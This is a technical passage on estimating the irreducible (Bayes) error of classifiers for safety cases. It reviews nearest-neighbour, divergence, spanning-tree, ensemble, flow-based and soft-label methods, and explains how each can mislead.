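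Computer security has a precedent for relying on such an estimate. *Bayes, not Naïve* (Cherubin, 2017) studies eavesdroppers who try to work out which web page someone is visiting from the size and timing of encrypted traffic. It uses a lower bound on the Bayes error as a guarantee that no attacker can achieve a lower error rate, whatever classifier they use. The estimated bound was 69% for a defence called Tamaraw, compared with 6.2% for ordinary Tor browser traffic. Cherubin states that the guarantee depends on the chosen features and holds strictly only with unlimited data. An attacker who finds more informative features could therefore achieve an error rate below the bound, as could a developer who finds a better embedding.

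### Snoopy

Snoopy, the feasibility paper's system, chooses an embedding by trying many. The user supplies a labelled dataset and a target accuracy. Snoopy finds the single-neighbour error rate for each embedding, converts it with the Cover–Hart formula and keeps the lowest result. It reports the target as "realistic" if this result is no higher than the error rate the target allows, and as "unrealistic" otherwise. It is meant to stop teams from spending money on models that can't succeed because too many labels are wrong.

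Taking the lowest result makes sense if every embedding gives an estimate above the true Bayes error, because the lowest is then the closest. Renggli and colleagues believe, based on their experiments, that this is usually the case. When it is, Snoopy's output is an upper bound on the Bayes error, although they present it as an estimated lower bound.

Under this condition, a "realistic" verdict is correct, which suits Snoopy's original purpose. But a developer who wants to call the remaining errors unavoidable would cite the "unrealistic" verdict, which is less reliable. In the example above, a target accuracy of 94% allows an error rate of 6%. Snoopy's estimate of 6.5% would make the target "unrealistic", although the best classifier reaches 95%. Renggli and colleagues advise more caution with this verdict. They name two possible causes of a mistake, too little data and embeddings that lose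 information, and a developer can fix either.

The researchers tested Snoopy on three image datasets and three collections of text reviews, with the original labels and with 20% or 40% of the labels randomised. They compared its estimates with the error rates of trained models, including logistic regression, a simple classifier run on the same embeddings. Snoopy's estimates were usually as good or better, and much faster to obtain. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes of small photographs, Snoopy took about 16 minutes on one graphics processor, while training a single strong model took almost 10 hours. On film reviews from IMDB, however, the best logistic regression had a lower error rate than Snoopy's estimate of the limit, so that estimate was not a valid lower bound.

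The choice of embedding made a large difference on the text datasets, including two sets of film reviews, IMDB and SST2. On IMDB, the gap between the estimate and the best known error rate was twice as large with the sentence encoder USE-Large as with the language model XLNet. On SST2, the gap was 1.5 times as large with XLNet as with USE-Large. A safety case that reports an estimate from one embedding therefore does not show how much a different one would have lowered it.

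Snoopy's estimates also stayed within the theoretical bounds for noisy labels on versions of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 with real annotators' mistakes. The CIFAR-100 result is weak evidence, because the bounds run from about 6% to 92%. Snoopy was also tested on 19 small image tasks, each with 1,000 training examples, on which none of the embeddings had been trained. For most of these tasks, it gave a useful prediction of the best accuracy that existing models reached after further training. Such a prediction helps a team decide whether to start a project, but future models could do better.

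Snoopy plots how each estimate changes as the reference set grows, and an assessor should ask for this plot. If the curve is still falling, the neighbours are not yet close enough and the estimate is too high. A flat curve is less conclusive. In 20 dimensions, doubling the data removes only about 7% of the excess, so an estimate that is 3 points too high would fall by just 0.2 points, which is easy to mistake for no change. Renggli and colleagues also extend the curve to estimate how many more examples are needed to reach a target. This can suggest that a little more data would help, but it can't be used to estimate the Bayes error, because their formula always falls to zero eventually.

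### DataEval

DataEval, a Python library for checking datasets, includes a Bayes error function meant for questions close to those in a safety case. Its documentation page, *Bayes Error Rate*, gives the example of checking whether an operational requirement of 80% accuracy is achievable with the available images. If it isn't, according to the page, the problem has to change. The function can use either a nearest-neighbour method, with five neighbours as the recommended default, or a method that links all the images into a spanning tree.

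The example in DataEval's *Bayes Error Rate Estimation Tutorial* shows how easily such a check can go wrong. It uses 6,000 images of the handwritten digits 1, 4 and 9 from MNIST, a standard dataset, to test whether a classifier could tell them apart with 99% accuracy. Using raw pixels and the spanning-tree method, the function returns an error rate of 2.3%. The tutorial concludes that accuracy cannot exceed 97.7% and that the requirement therefore cannot be met.

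The best model that Renggli and colleagues list for MNIST misclassifies 13 of the 10,000 test images, an error rate of 0.13% across all ten digits. About 3,100 of the test images show a 1, 4 or 9. Even if all 13 errors were among them, the error rate on these digits would be about 0.4%, well within the 1% that the requirement allows.

The tutorial is wrong partly because it treats an upper bound on the Bayes error as the Bayes error itself. But the lower bound would also have been too high, because putting 2.3% into the Cover–Hart formula for three classes gives 1.2%, about three times the highest error rate the published model could have on these digits.

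The tutorial then merges 4 and 9 into one class, "not 1", and obtains a maximum accuracy of 99.5%, which meets the requirement. A team that followed this advice would stop trying to tell 4s from 9s, although published models already distinguish them with far better than 99% accuracy.

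## Estimating the limit from the overlap between classes

Nearest-neighbour methods work through the data one image at a time. Another family of methods compares whole classes by measuring the divergence between the distributions of images with and without a pedestrian. A divergence is a number that is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they differ more.

Suppose that half of a camera's night images contain a pedestrian, and that a classifier can use only their brightness.

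| Brightness | Share of images without a pedestrian | Share of images with a pedestrian | Smaller share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dark | 80% | 10% | 10% |
| Medium | 15% | 20% | 15% |
| Bright | 5% | 70% | 5% |

The best classifier chooses the more common class in each row and is wrong about the other. The last column adds up to an overlap of 30%, and since each class makes up half the images, the Bayes error is 15%. With complete overlap it would be 50%, and with none it would be zero. In general, if the two classes have shares p and q, and the densities f₀ and f₁ describe how often each class produces a given image,

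Bayes error = ∫ min{p f₀(x), q f₁(x)} dx

The integral is hard to estimate because the minimum switches abruptly from one class to the other where both are equally likely. Yasaei Sekeh, Noshad and colleagues (2018) write in *Convergence Rates for Empirical Estimation of Binary Classification Bounds* that researchers have therefore concentrated on bounds that replace the minimum with a smoother function.

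### The Bhattacharyya and Henze–Penrose bounds

The Bhattacharyya bounds use the geometric mean of the two quantities, which is never less than the smaller one. With BC = 2∫√(p f₀(x) · q f₁(x)) dx,

(1 − √(1 − BC²)) / 2 ≤ Bayes error ≤ BC / 2

These bounds are popular because BC has an exact formula for many standard distributions, but they are loose. In the smudge task from the first section, the Bayes error is 6.1%, while the bounds are 3.1% and 17.4%.

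Berisha, Wisler and colleagues (2014), in *Empirically Estimable Classification Bounds Based on a Nonparametric Divergence Measure*, derived tighter bounds from the Henze–Penrose divergence. In the form they use for the bounds, it is

D = ∫ (p f₀(x) − q f₁(x))² / (p f₀(x) + q f₁(x)) dx

and the bounds are

(1 − √D) / 2 ≤ Bayes error ≤ (1 − D) / 2

D is the average of (2η(x) − 1)² over all images. An image that is equally likely to belong to either class contributes 0, and one whose class is certain contributes 1. Berisha and colleagues prove that these bounds are tighter than the Bhattacharyya bounds when the classes are equally common. These bounds are also tighter in the smudge task, at 4.6% and 8.8%.

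These figures exactly match those from the Cover–Hart formula for that task, because (2η − 1)² equals 1 − 4η(1 − η). D is therefore 1 − 2r, where r is the rate at which two independent labels of the same image disagree. Replacing D with 1 − 2r turns the Henze–Penrose bounds into the Cover–Hart bounds. A developer who reports both has estimated one quantity in two ways, and their agreement doesn't show where between the bounds the Bayes error lies.

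The standard Henze–Penrose divergence differs from D when the classes are not equally common, and confusing the two can give a badly wrong estimate. Suppose 1% of images contain a pedestrian and nothing in the images distinguishes them from the rest. The standard divergence is zero because the two classes have identical distributions, but D is 0.96. The correct bounds on the Bayes error are 1% and 2%, and its true value is 1%. Putting the standard divergence into the formula instead gives 50% for both bounds.

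### Counting edges in a spanning tree

The Henze–Penrose divergence is attractive because nobody has to estimate the densities to obtain it. The procedure works directly on the labelled examples:

1. Pool the examples from both classes and measure the distance between every pair.
2. Join the closest pair. Keep adding the shortest link that connects two separate groups, until all the examples form one network. This is the minimum spanning tree, and for n examples it has n − 1 links, or edges.
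3. Count the mixed edges, those that join examples with different labels. Call the number M.
4. Estimate D as 1 − 2M/n, and put it into the bounds.

Suppose there are 1,000 examples of each class and the tree has 190 mixed edges. Then D is 1 − 380/2,000, or 0.81. Its square root is 0.9, so the lower bound is 5% and the upper bound is 9.5%. If a model's error rate is 9.5%, between zero and 4.5 percentage points of that error could be reducible.

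With enough data, each edge joins two nearly identical images, as a nearest-neighbour link does, so the share of mixed edges approaches r. If the classes overlap completely and are equally common, about half the edges are mixed and both bounds are near 50%. If the classes are far apart, a single mixed edge connects them and both bounds are near zero.

With limited data, the edges can be too long, just as nearest neighbours can be too far away. The resulting bias, meaning the average error over many datasets, can push even the "lower bound" above the Bayes error. Yasaei Sekeh and colleagues prove that the bias of M/n shrinks at least as fast as n^(−γ²/(d(γ + 1))), where d is the number of features and γ, between 0 and 1, describes how smooth the densities are. At γ = 1, the smoothest case in the theorem, a density differs between two images by at most a constant times the distance between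 them. With 20 features, the guaranteed rate is n^(−1/40), so halving the bound on the bias takes about a trillion times as much data. The bias may shrink faster in practice. The variance, which measures random scatter, falls in proportion to 1/n regardless of the number of features.

*Rate-Optimal Meta Learning of Classification Error* (Noshad Iranzad and Hero, 2017) replaces the tree with links from each example to its kth nearest neighbour. This gives a better guarantee, with bias that shrinks roughly as (k/n)^(γ/d). But in the paper's simulation with two features, the tree was slightly more accurate than links to five neighbours.

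Like nearest-neighbour methods, the tree underestimates the limit if it links consecutive video frames, and its estimate holds only for the mix of classes in the dataset.

### More than two classes

Extending the method to many classes by building a tree for every pair and adding up the results takes 45 trees for ten classes and 4,950 for 100. The sum can also be useless as an upper bound. If ten equally common classes are indistinguishable, the Bayes error is 90%, but the pairwise upper bound is 450%, because the sum counts the same confusion once for every pair.

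Yasaei Sekeh, Oselio and Hero (2018), in *Learning to Bound the Multi-class Bayes Error*, instead build a single tree from all the examples. They estimate the upper bound by counting the mixed edges between any two classes and dividing the total by n. The lower bound again comes from the Cover–Hart formula for the given number of classes. In the example of ten indistinguishable classes, about 90% of the edges are mixed, and both bounds are 90%. They prove that the new bounds are at least as tight as the pairwise ones, but leave open how quickly the estimates converge.

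Its test on the MNIST dataset of handwritten digits shows how much the result depends on the features. The researchers compressed each image to a few numbers, called principal components, before building the tree.

| Principal components | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 24.7% | 42.7% |
| 8 | 7.0% | 13.5% |
| 16 | 2.9% | 5.8% |
| 32 | 2.0% | 4.0% |

The paper's evidence for the lower bound is that three simple classifiers all had higher error rates, the best being 2.6% with 32 components. This is weak evidence, because a classifier can disprove a lower bound by beating it but cannot prove one, and these classifiers were not strong. Even if 2.0% is a valid lower bound for the compressed digits, it is about 15 times the best published error rate for the full images, 0.13%.

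### Estimating the densities first

Another approach, called plug-in estimation, is to estimate f₀ and f₁ from the data and put the estimates into whichever formula is needed. A kernel density estimate places a small bump on each example and adds up the bumps. The width of the bumps is called the bandwidth.

Choosing the bandwidth is difficult. Suppose two equally common classes follow bell curves whose centres are four standard deviations apart. The Bayes error is then 2.3%. Wide bumps make the classes appear to overlap more than they do. Even with unlimited data, a bandwidth of half a standard deviation raises the estimate to 3.7%, and a bandwidth of one standard deviation raises it to 7.9%. If the bumps are very narrow, each example sits on its own isolated peak, so the classes hardly seem to overlap at the examples and the estimate can fall almost to zero. In a safety case, too wide a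 bandwidth is the more dangerous mistake, because overestimating the limit makes fixable errors look irreducible.

Nearest-neighbour density estimates have the same problem. They measure the distance from a point to its kth nearest example, so k takes the place of the bandwidth. *Ensemble Estimation of Distributional Functionals via k-Nearest Neighbors* (Moon, Sricharan and Hero, 2017) shows that even with the best choice of k, the bias shrinks only as n^(−1/(d + 1)). The theorem assumes that the densities have at least two derivatives and stay above some positive level.

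Kernel estimates are also inaccurate near the edge of the range of possible inputs, where part of each bump falls outside the range. A pixel can't be darker than black, so much of a night image lies on such an edge. Some kernel methods correct for this, but Noshad, Moon and colleagues (2017) point out in *Direct Estimation of Information Divergence Using Nearest Neighbor Ratios* that the correction requires knowing where the edge is and becomes complicated with many features.

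### Cancelling the bias with weighted ensembles

A weighted ensemble combines estimates made with several neighbourhood sizes so that their biases cancel. The weights can be chosen without knowing how large the bias is, as long as we know how it changes with the radius of the neighbourhood. For example, suppose the bias is proportional to the radius and the true value is 6%. If a radius of 1 gives 7%, a radius of 2 gives 8%, and twice the first estimate minus the second is 6%.

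In practice the bias has several terms, and their number grows with the number of features. Moon and Hero (2014), in *Multivariate f-Divergence Estimation With Confidence*, cancel these terms by taking a weighted combination of estimates from enough neighbourhood sizes, with the weights calculated in advance. They keep the weights small, because large weights with opposite signs magnify random noise. The mean squared error of the combined estimate falls as 1/n for any number of features, where n is the sample size, so four times as much data halves the typical error.

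For this rate, Moon, Sricharan and Hero require the densities to have at least d derivatives, or just over d/2 for certain divergences. If the densities have only s derivatives, and s is less than d, their general method guarantees a mean squared error of n^(−s/d). At that rate, halving the typical error with two derivatives and 20 features takes about a million times as much data. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 features, and nobody could confirm from a dataset that the density of such images has thousands of derivatives.

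The cancellation fails if the bias follows a different pattern. If the bias grows with the square root of the radius, the two estimates in the example are 7% and 7.4%, and the same weights give 6.6%, an overestimate that could be mistaken for a corrected figure.

Moon and Hero also prove that the distribution of the ensemble's random error approaches a bell curve, which makes confidence intervals possible. These intervals account for the noise in an estimated bound, but not for the gap between the bound and the Bayes error or the bias that remains when the densities are too rough.

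Ensembles can estimate bounds that are much tighter than the Henze–Penrose ones. In *Meta Learning of Bounds on the Bayes Classifier Error*, Moon, Delouille and Hero (2015) tested a lower bound that replaces the minimum with a close, smooth approximation. At the setting they used, the bound is at most 0.14 percentage points below the Bayes error if the densities are known exactly. This removes the factor of two, but the densities still have to be estimated from data. In their simulations with only 50 examples per class, the estimated lower bounds, including the Henze–Penrose ones, often exceeded the true Bayes error. With 1,000 examples per class, the Henze–Penrose estimates exceeded the true error more often with ten features than with one.

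### Estimating the Bayes error itself

Noshad, Xu and Hero (2019) estimate the Bayes error directly instead of bounding it in *Learning to Benchmark*. They draw a ball of fixed radius around each example and count the members of each class inside it. The counts give an estimate of the ratio f₁/f₀ at that point, and hence of the class probability. If a ball contains eight images with a pedestrian and two without, the best answer there is "pedestrian", with an estimated 20% chance of being wrong. Averaging this chance of error over all the examples gives an estimate of the Bayes error.

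A large ball mixes images with different class probabilities, while a small one contains too few images for a reliable count. With the best radius, the mean squared error falls as n^(−2γ/(γ + d)), for γ between 0 and 1. To improve on this, Noshad and colleagues take a weighted average of the density ratios from more than d radii before applying the minimum. They report a mean squared error of order 1/n if the densities have at least d derivatives. The ordinary ensemble theory does not cover the Bayes error because the minimum switches abruptly, so this result needed its own proof. That proof has a gap because it applies a variance bound for an average over all the examples to the ratio at a single point, where a ball holds only about √n examples and the noise is much greater.

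The table compares the guarantees for 20 features, taking γ as 1 wherever it appears.

| Method | Smoothness assumed | Error shrinks as | Data needed to halve it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spanning tree (bias only) | γ = 1 | n^(−1/40) | 1 trillion times |
| Links to the kth neighbour (bias only) | γ = 1 | about n^(−1/20) | 1 million times |
| Nearest-neighbour densities (bias only) | 2 derivatives | n^(−1/21) | 2 million times |
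| Balls of one radius | γ = 1 | n^(−1/21) | 2 million times |
| Weighted ensembles | 20 derivatives | n^(−1/2) | 4 times |

The method also requires the user to supply a lower limit C_L and an upper limit C_U for the densities, which *Practical estimation of the optimal classification error with soft labels and calibration* (2025) criticises as potentially impractical. An assessor has another reason to ask for these limits, since assuming them can impose a minimum Bayes error. If both densities stay above C_L over the same range of images, every image could have come from either class, so the Bayes error cannot be zero. It must be at least the share of the rarer class multiplied by C_L/C_U. With equally common classes and a ratio of one tenth, the assumption alone implies a Bayes error of at least 5%. Noshad and colleagues allow loose limits, so a developer can make this minimum very low.

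They also propose to stop collecting data or training the model once its error rate falls within the confidence interval around the estimated Bayes error. In a safety case, this rule creates a perverse incentive to collect less data, because a smaller dataset gives a wider interval, which a poor model can reach more easily.

### Synthetic data with a known Bayes error

All these methods approximate the Bayes error of the real data. *Evaluating State-of-the-Art Classification Models Against Bayes Optimality*, by Theisen and colleagues, instead uses a model that approximates the data and calculates that model's Bayes error exactly. The model is a normalizing flow, a neural network that turns random numbers into realistic images through reversible steps.

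The researchers give each class a bell-shaped cloud of points, with the same shape but a different centre, and train the network to turn each point into an image of its class. For two equally common classes, the Bayes error of the clouds is 1 − Φ(δ/2), where δ is the distance between the centres in standard deviations and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A distance of four gives 2.3%, as in the bandwidth example. For more than two classes, the researchers calculate the error by numerical integration. The images have the same Bayes error as the clouds because running the network backwards recovers the original points.

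Raising a setting called the temperature spreads the clouds out without moving their centres. In the two-class example, doubling the spread cuts the distance between the centres to two standard deviations and raises the Bayes error to 15.9%. The researchers varied the temperature to make easier and harder versions of MNIST and of Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing photographs, each with 60,000 training images.

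On the easy versions, modern networks came close to the Bayes error, but the gap widened on the harder ones. At the standard temperature for Fashion-MNIST, a Wide-ResNet did better than three older designs, but its error was still well above the Bayes error, even though the same design was among the best on the real photographs. A developer whose strong model has stopped improving therefore can't assume that it has reached the limit. The gap may be a different size on real images, which could be easier to learn than synthetic ones.

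The paper also uses the flows to estimate the Bayes error of real datasets. Here are some of its estimates, next to the lowest error rates it lists for real models.

| Dataset | Bayes error of the flow | Lowest listed error rate |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.01% | 0.16% |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 0.76% | 0.99% |
| CIFAR-10 | 2.46% | 0.30% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 3.36% | 3.09% |
| CIFAR-100 | 4.59% | 3.92% |

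On six of the paper's 11 datasets, including the last three here, a real model had a lower error rate than the supposed limit. For CIFAR-10, the difference is far too large to be due to chance. A developer with a 2.5% error rate on that dataset would have concluded that almost nothing was left to fix, when at least 2.2 percentage points were reducible.

The researchers measured how well each flow fitted its data, and the poor fit for CIFAR-10 suggested that its estimate might be wrong. But the flow for one version of EMNIST, a larger set of handwritten characters, fitted well and still had a Bayes error of 9.5%, higher than a real model's error of 9.0%. The researchers acknowledge that there is no obvious way to tell how close a flow's Bayes error is to that of the real data. Memory also limited the method to images of 32 by 32 pixels, far smaller than those from a car's camera.

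### Choosing a method and recognising failure

The spanning tree is a sensible starting point for data with a handful of features and thousands of examples, because it needs no bandwidth and gives a range. Moon, Delouille and Hero also recommend starting with the Henze–Penrose bounds, and trying the tighter lower bound only if they indicate a Bayes error below about 20% and there is enough data. A weighted ensemble is easier to justify for a few sensor readings with smooth noise than for images. Where engineers have a trustworthy physical model of the sensor, they can calculate the overlap from it without estimating densities. Camera images usually need an embedding first. Flows are best used to check whether a training process can reach a known optimum, not to find the limit for real images.

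The clearest sign that an estimate is wrong is a real model with an error rate below the estimated limit by more than chance would explain. Developers should also vary the bandwidth, the radius and the number of features, and repeat the estimate with more data. If the result keeps changing, it depends on those choices as well as the task. An ensemble with negative weights can return an impossible value, such as a Bayes error below zero. Noshad and colleagues' basic formula treats the two classes differently, so developers can also check it by swapping them. If the estimate changes a lot, there is too little data.

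Methods that pass these checks can still give very different estimates. For MNIST, the spanning tree with 32 components gives a lower bound of 2.0%, Noshad and colleagues estimate the Bayes error at 0.14%, and the flow gives 0.01%. One model's published error rate of 0.13% rules out the first figure for the full images but is compatible with the other two. That model has no fixable errors left if the Bayes error is about 0.14%, but more than nine tenths of its errors are fixable if it is 0.01%.

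## Estimating the limit from repeated labels

Nearest-neighbour and overlap methods both depend on judging how similar two images are, which is hard to do well with thousands of pixels. Repeated labels avoid this comparison. Several people label the same image, and the fraction who choose each class estimates that class's probability. If 14 of 20 annotators choose "pedestrian", the estimated probability of that class, called a soft label, is 0.7.

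### Averaging the smaller probability

Ishida, Yamane and colleagues (2022), in *Is the Performance of My Deep Network Too Good to Be True?*, use soft labels to estimate the Bayes error directly. For n images and two classes,

estimate = (1/n) Σ min{η(xᵢ), 1 − η(xᵢ)}

This is the formula for the Bayes error with a sample in place of the whole population. In the smudge task from the first section, exact soft labels for a typical sample of images give the correct estimate, 6.1%.

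The images don't appear in the formula, so the number of pixels doesn't affect the estimate's accuracy. If the soft labels are exact, the estimate is right on average and, for n images, has at least a 95% chance of being within √(ln 40 / (8n)) of the Bayes error. That margin is 2.1 percentage points for 1,000 images and 0.7 points for 10,000. Halving it takes four times as many images.

Nobody even needs to keep the images. Ishida and colleagues give the example of a hospital that records its doctors' decisions and their confidence but no patient data. They also derive a version for datasets that contain only positive cases. If θ is the share of positives in operation and E₊ is the average over positive images,

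Bayes error = θ E₊[min{1, (1 − η(x))/η(x)}]

A developer with a log of confirmed pedestrians could use this formula, given a good estimate of how common pedestrians are.

The limit is hard to estimate because nobody knows the class probabilities. One shortcut is to train a network and use its predicted probabilities as soft labels. In most of Ishida and colleagues' simulations, this underestimated the Bayes error because networks trained on hard labels tend to be overconfident.

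### Too few annotators

The usual substitute for the true class probability is the share of votes from a limited number of annotators. Suppose an image has a 0.7 probability of being "pedestrian", so the best classifier is wrong about it 30% of the time. Three annotators answer independently, each choosing "pedestrian" with the same probability. They all agree 37% of the time, and the image then contributes zero to the estimate. The other 63% of the time they split two to one, and it contributes one third. The average contribution is 0.21, which is below the correct value of 0.30.

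| Labels per image | Expected estimate, η = 0.7 | Expected estimate, smudge task |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0% |
| 3 | 21% | 4.4% |
| 5 | 25% | 5.1% |
| 50 | 30% | 6.1% |
| True value | 30% | 6.1% |

In *Practical estimation of the optimal classification error with soft labels and calibration*, Ushio and colleagues prove that this estimate is never above the Bayes error on average. Underestimating is less dangerous than overestimating in a safety case, because it makes irreducible errors look fixable. A few annotators can therefore supply a valid lower bound, once the developer subtracts a margin for sampling noise. Nearest neighbours can't provide such a bound with limited data. The bound is valid only if the votes come from the right distribution, and much of the rest of this section explains why that is hard to achieve.

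Ishida and colleagues proved that the shortfall disappears as the number of labels grows, but their guarantee is weak. For 10,000 images with 50 labels each, Ushio and colleagues calculate that it allows a shortfall of 0.557, which is no guarantee at all because a two-class Bayes error can't exceed 0.5. They replace it with a limit that depends on how clear each image is. With m labels, the average shortfall for one image is at most

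min{η(1 − η) / (m|2η − 1|), √(π/(2m))}

With 50 labels, this is 0.1 percentage points for an image with η = 0.95 and 17.7 points for one with η = 0.5, although the actual shortfall in the second case is 5.6 points. The bias therefore shrinks quickly with more labels when most images are clear, but slowly when many are ambiguous.

Applying the new limit to a whole dataset requires only an upper bound on the Bayes error, such as the error rate of a good model. Ushio and colleagues use CIFAR-10H, which has about 50 labels for each CIFAR-10 test image, and merge the classes into animals and everything else. A Vision Transformer, a type of neural network for images, has an error rate of 0.05% on that task. Using this rate lowers the limit on the shortfall from 0.557 to 0.00276.

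This is a poor example of the theorem's usefulness because simple arithmetic gives a tighter limit. An estimate can't be negative, so if the Bayes error is at most 0.0005, the estimate can't fall short of it by more than 0.0005. The theorem is more useful on harder tasks. If the best model has an error rate of 10%, for example, the theorem limits the shortfall with 50 labels to about 6.6 percentage points.

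Ishida and colleagues also remove the bias another way, by counting the votes against the more likely class for each image instead of the votes for whichever class has fewer. At η = 0.7, the votes against "pedestrian" average 30% with any number of annotators. But anyone who knows the more likely class for every image already has the best possible classifier. A developer who uses a model's answers instead is measuring how often the model disagrees with the annotators. That is the model's error rate on their labels, so it is an upper bound on the limit.

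These results concern averages over many images, and a few votes are weak evidence about any single image. Three annotators all agree 37% of the time when η is 0.7, and they split two to one 27% of the time when η is 0.9. In the paper on the meaning of emotions, Inoshita argues that a realistic number of annotators can't determine the irreducible uncertainty of an individual item, however confident a model is about it. A developer therefore can't use a split vote among three people to show that a particular miss was unavoidable.

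### Two labels per image

Two independent labels per image are enough to bound the irreducible error. The share of images on which the two labels differ estimates the disagreement rate, r. Nearest-neighbour methods approximate r by using the label of a similar image as the second label. Here both labels belong to the same image, so the Cover–Hart bounds apply without unlimited data, and r is the upper bound.

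Suppose pairs of annotators label 10,000 images from the smudge task and disagree on 880. The 95% confidence interval for the disagreement rate r is 8.2% to 9.4%, which puts the Bayes error between 4.3% and 9.4%.

More images would narrow the confidence interval, but only more labels per image can close the gap between the bounds. Two labels per image couldn't distinguish the two earlier tasks with r at 10%, whose Bayes errors were 5.3% and 10%. With ten labels per image, the direct estimate averages 5.3% for the first task and 7.5% for the second.

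Independence means that, for a given image, one label carries no information about the other. Annotators must not see or discuss each other's answers. Two labels from the same person aren't independent, because that person may remember the image or repeat a mistake. The annotators should also be chosen at random for each image. If a cautious person always gives the first label and a careless one always gives the second, their rate of disagreement may be far from the rate for annotators in general.

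If the second annotator can see the first answer and copies it half the time, disagreement in the smudge task falls from 8.8% to 4.4%, which is below the true Bayes error of 6.1% and so no longer an upper bound. The lower bound remains valid, because copying can only reduce it. Careless slips can make the lower bound too high. If each annotator presses the wrong key for a random 2% of images, it rises to 6.4%, and a developer whose model also had a 6.4% error rate could wrongly claim that none of its errors were fixable.

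Disagreement also depends on the operating conditions. *Structured Credal Learning* (Venkatesh, Hüllermeier and colleagues, 2026) simulates two annotators who switch from one class to the other at different points on a scale, so they disagree only about inputs between those points. A modest shift in the inputs barely changes the disagreement rate if the inputs stay where both annotators give the same answer, but raises it sharply if many inputs move into the range where they disagree. In driving, annotators might agree on nearly every daytime image but differ at dusk, so their daytime disagreement rate could not be used to estimate the limit at dusk.

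Independent labels of the true state are harder to get than independent opinions about it. If lidar shows that a smudge in a camera image was a person, checking the lidar again will give the same label, however ambiguous the image is. Repeated labels therefore usually measure how well a classifier could predict an annotator's answer, and a safety case needs to connect that to what was on the road.

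### What went wrong with CIFAR-10H

CIFAR-10H's repeated labels were collected very differently from the original CIFAR-10 labels. The original labels came from web searches for words such as "frog" and "truck", which found full-size photographs. The photographs were then shrunk to 32 by 32 pixels, and people removed mislabelled ones. For CIFAR-10H, a separate team showed annotators the shrunken test images and asked them to choose one of the ten classes. Each image received between 47 and 63 answers.

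Ishida and colleagues merged the ten classes into two groups in four ways, such as animals against artifacts and land against water or sky. In all four cases, the Vision Transformer's error rate was lower than the estimated Bayes error. That is impossible if the estimate is right for the labels used to score the model.

They first suspected that the model had in effect seen the test images. About 3% of them have duplicates or near-duplicates in the training data. The model did slightly worse on a version of the test set with the duplicates replaced, and much worse on a completely new test set. Some overfitting was therefore plausible, but the model's error rate was below the supposed limit even on the new images.

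The better explanation was that the annotators disagreed more than the original labels warranted, because a shrunken photograph of a frog is harder to recognise than the original. To check this, Ishida and colleagues scored the model against the annotators' answers instead, drawing one at random for each test image and repeating this 20 times. The model's error rate rose to the estimated Bayes error or slightly above it.

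They conclude that the Vision Transformer has reached, or nearly reached, the Bayes error for CIFAR-10H. This may be true of predicting annotators' answers, but the model might still be able to do better on the original labels. Suppose annotators vote against the correct class 1% of the time on average. A model that always gives the correct class has an error rate of 1% against their votes. A second model that is wrong on 0.2% of images, all of them clear ones, has an error rate of about 1.2%, so it appears close to the limit even though all its mistakes are fixable.

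The mismatch also undermines the 0.00276 figure for the annotator-number bias. The theorem requires an upper bound on the Bayes error for the annotators' labels, but the 0.05% error rate came from the original labels.

### Correcting the soft labels

Ushio and colleagues propose a correction that keeps the annotators' votes but adjusts them to match labels the developer trusts. The method needs a soft label and one trusted hard label for each image. For driving data, later frames or lidar could supply the trusted label.

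1. Sort the images by soft label, from lowest to highest.
2. Fit a curve to the trusted labels, written as 0 and 1, that never decreases and has the smallest possible squared error. In practice, whenever a value is higher than the next one, replace both with their average, and keep merging until no value is higher than the next.
3. Use the height of the curve as each image's corrected soft label.
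4. Average the smaller of the corrected label and 1 minus that label.

The fitting step is called isotonic calibration. Here is a small example with eight images.

| Share of votes for "pedestrian" | Trusted label | Corrected soft label |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.4 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 0.6 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 0.7 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.8 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 1 |

The raw votes give an estimated Bayes error of 27.5%. The correction lowers it to 12.5%, because the annotators were much less certain than the trusted labels justify. A real estimate needs thousands of images, since a curve fitted to only a few will follow chance patterns and usually underestimate the Bayes error.

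The method assumes that an image with a larger share of pedestrian votes than another is also more likely to contain a pedestrian. The annotators can be too hesitant or lean towards one answer, as long as they do so in the same way for all images. Ushio and colleagues prove that, under this assumption, the estimate approaches the Bayes error as the number of images n grows, with a margin that shrinks at least as fast as n^(−1/3). Halving that guaranteed margin takes eight times as many images. They don't give the constant that multiplies this rate, so a developer can't use the theorem to calculate the margin in percentage points.

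Soft labels can be calibrated and still give a wrong estimate of the Bayes error. They are calibrated if, for example, 70% of the images labelled 0.7 contain a pedestrian. Suppose half of all images clearly contain a pedestrian and the other half clearly don't, so the Bayes error is zero. A method that gives every image a soft label of 0.5 is calibrated, because half of those images contain a pedestrian. But the estimated Bayes error is 50%, because the labels don't distinguish images with a pedestrian from images without one.

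The same thing happens on a smaller scale whenever the vote shares rank images in the wrong order. If annotators overlook people in dark images, a smudge with a class probability of 0.6 might get 20% of the votes, while a lamp post with a probability of 0.3 gets 50%. A curve that never decreases can't give the smudge a higher value than the post, so it gives both a value in between. This averaging can only raise the estimate, just as compressing an input can only raise the Bayes error. With plenty of data, the corrected estimate is therefore either right or too high, and too high is the dangerous direction for a safety case. The exception is when annotators see more than the model does, such as a sharper image, because their votes can then make the limit look lower than it is for the model's input.

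Ushio and colleagues tested the effect of wrong orderings on 10,000 simulated examples. The estimates were almost indistinguishable from the truth as long as fewer than 2.5% of pairs were in the wrong order. When the soft labels were averages of 50 votes, isotonic calibration was less accurate but still fairly close. An assessor can't measure the share of misordered pairs on real images, because the true class probabilities are unknown, but they can compare groups of images with the same share of votes. If the trusted labels show pedestrians in 60% of the dark images and 20% of the bright ones, the ordering assumption is false.

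### Results on clothes, sentences and conference papers

For CIFAR-10, estimates of the Bayes error from the raw votes were far too high, and all the calibration methods that Ushio and colleagues tried gave much more plausible values. Results for Fashion-MNIST were similar, except for histogram binning with 25 groups. This method sorts the soft labels into groups and replaces each label with its group's average trusted label, and its estimate was well above an ordinary network's error rate. Isotonic calibration gave a reasonable value.

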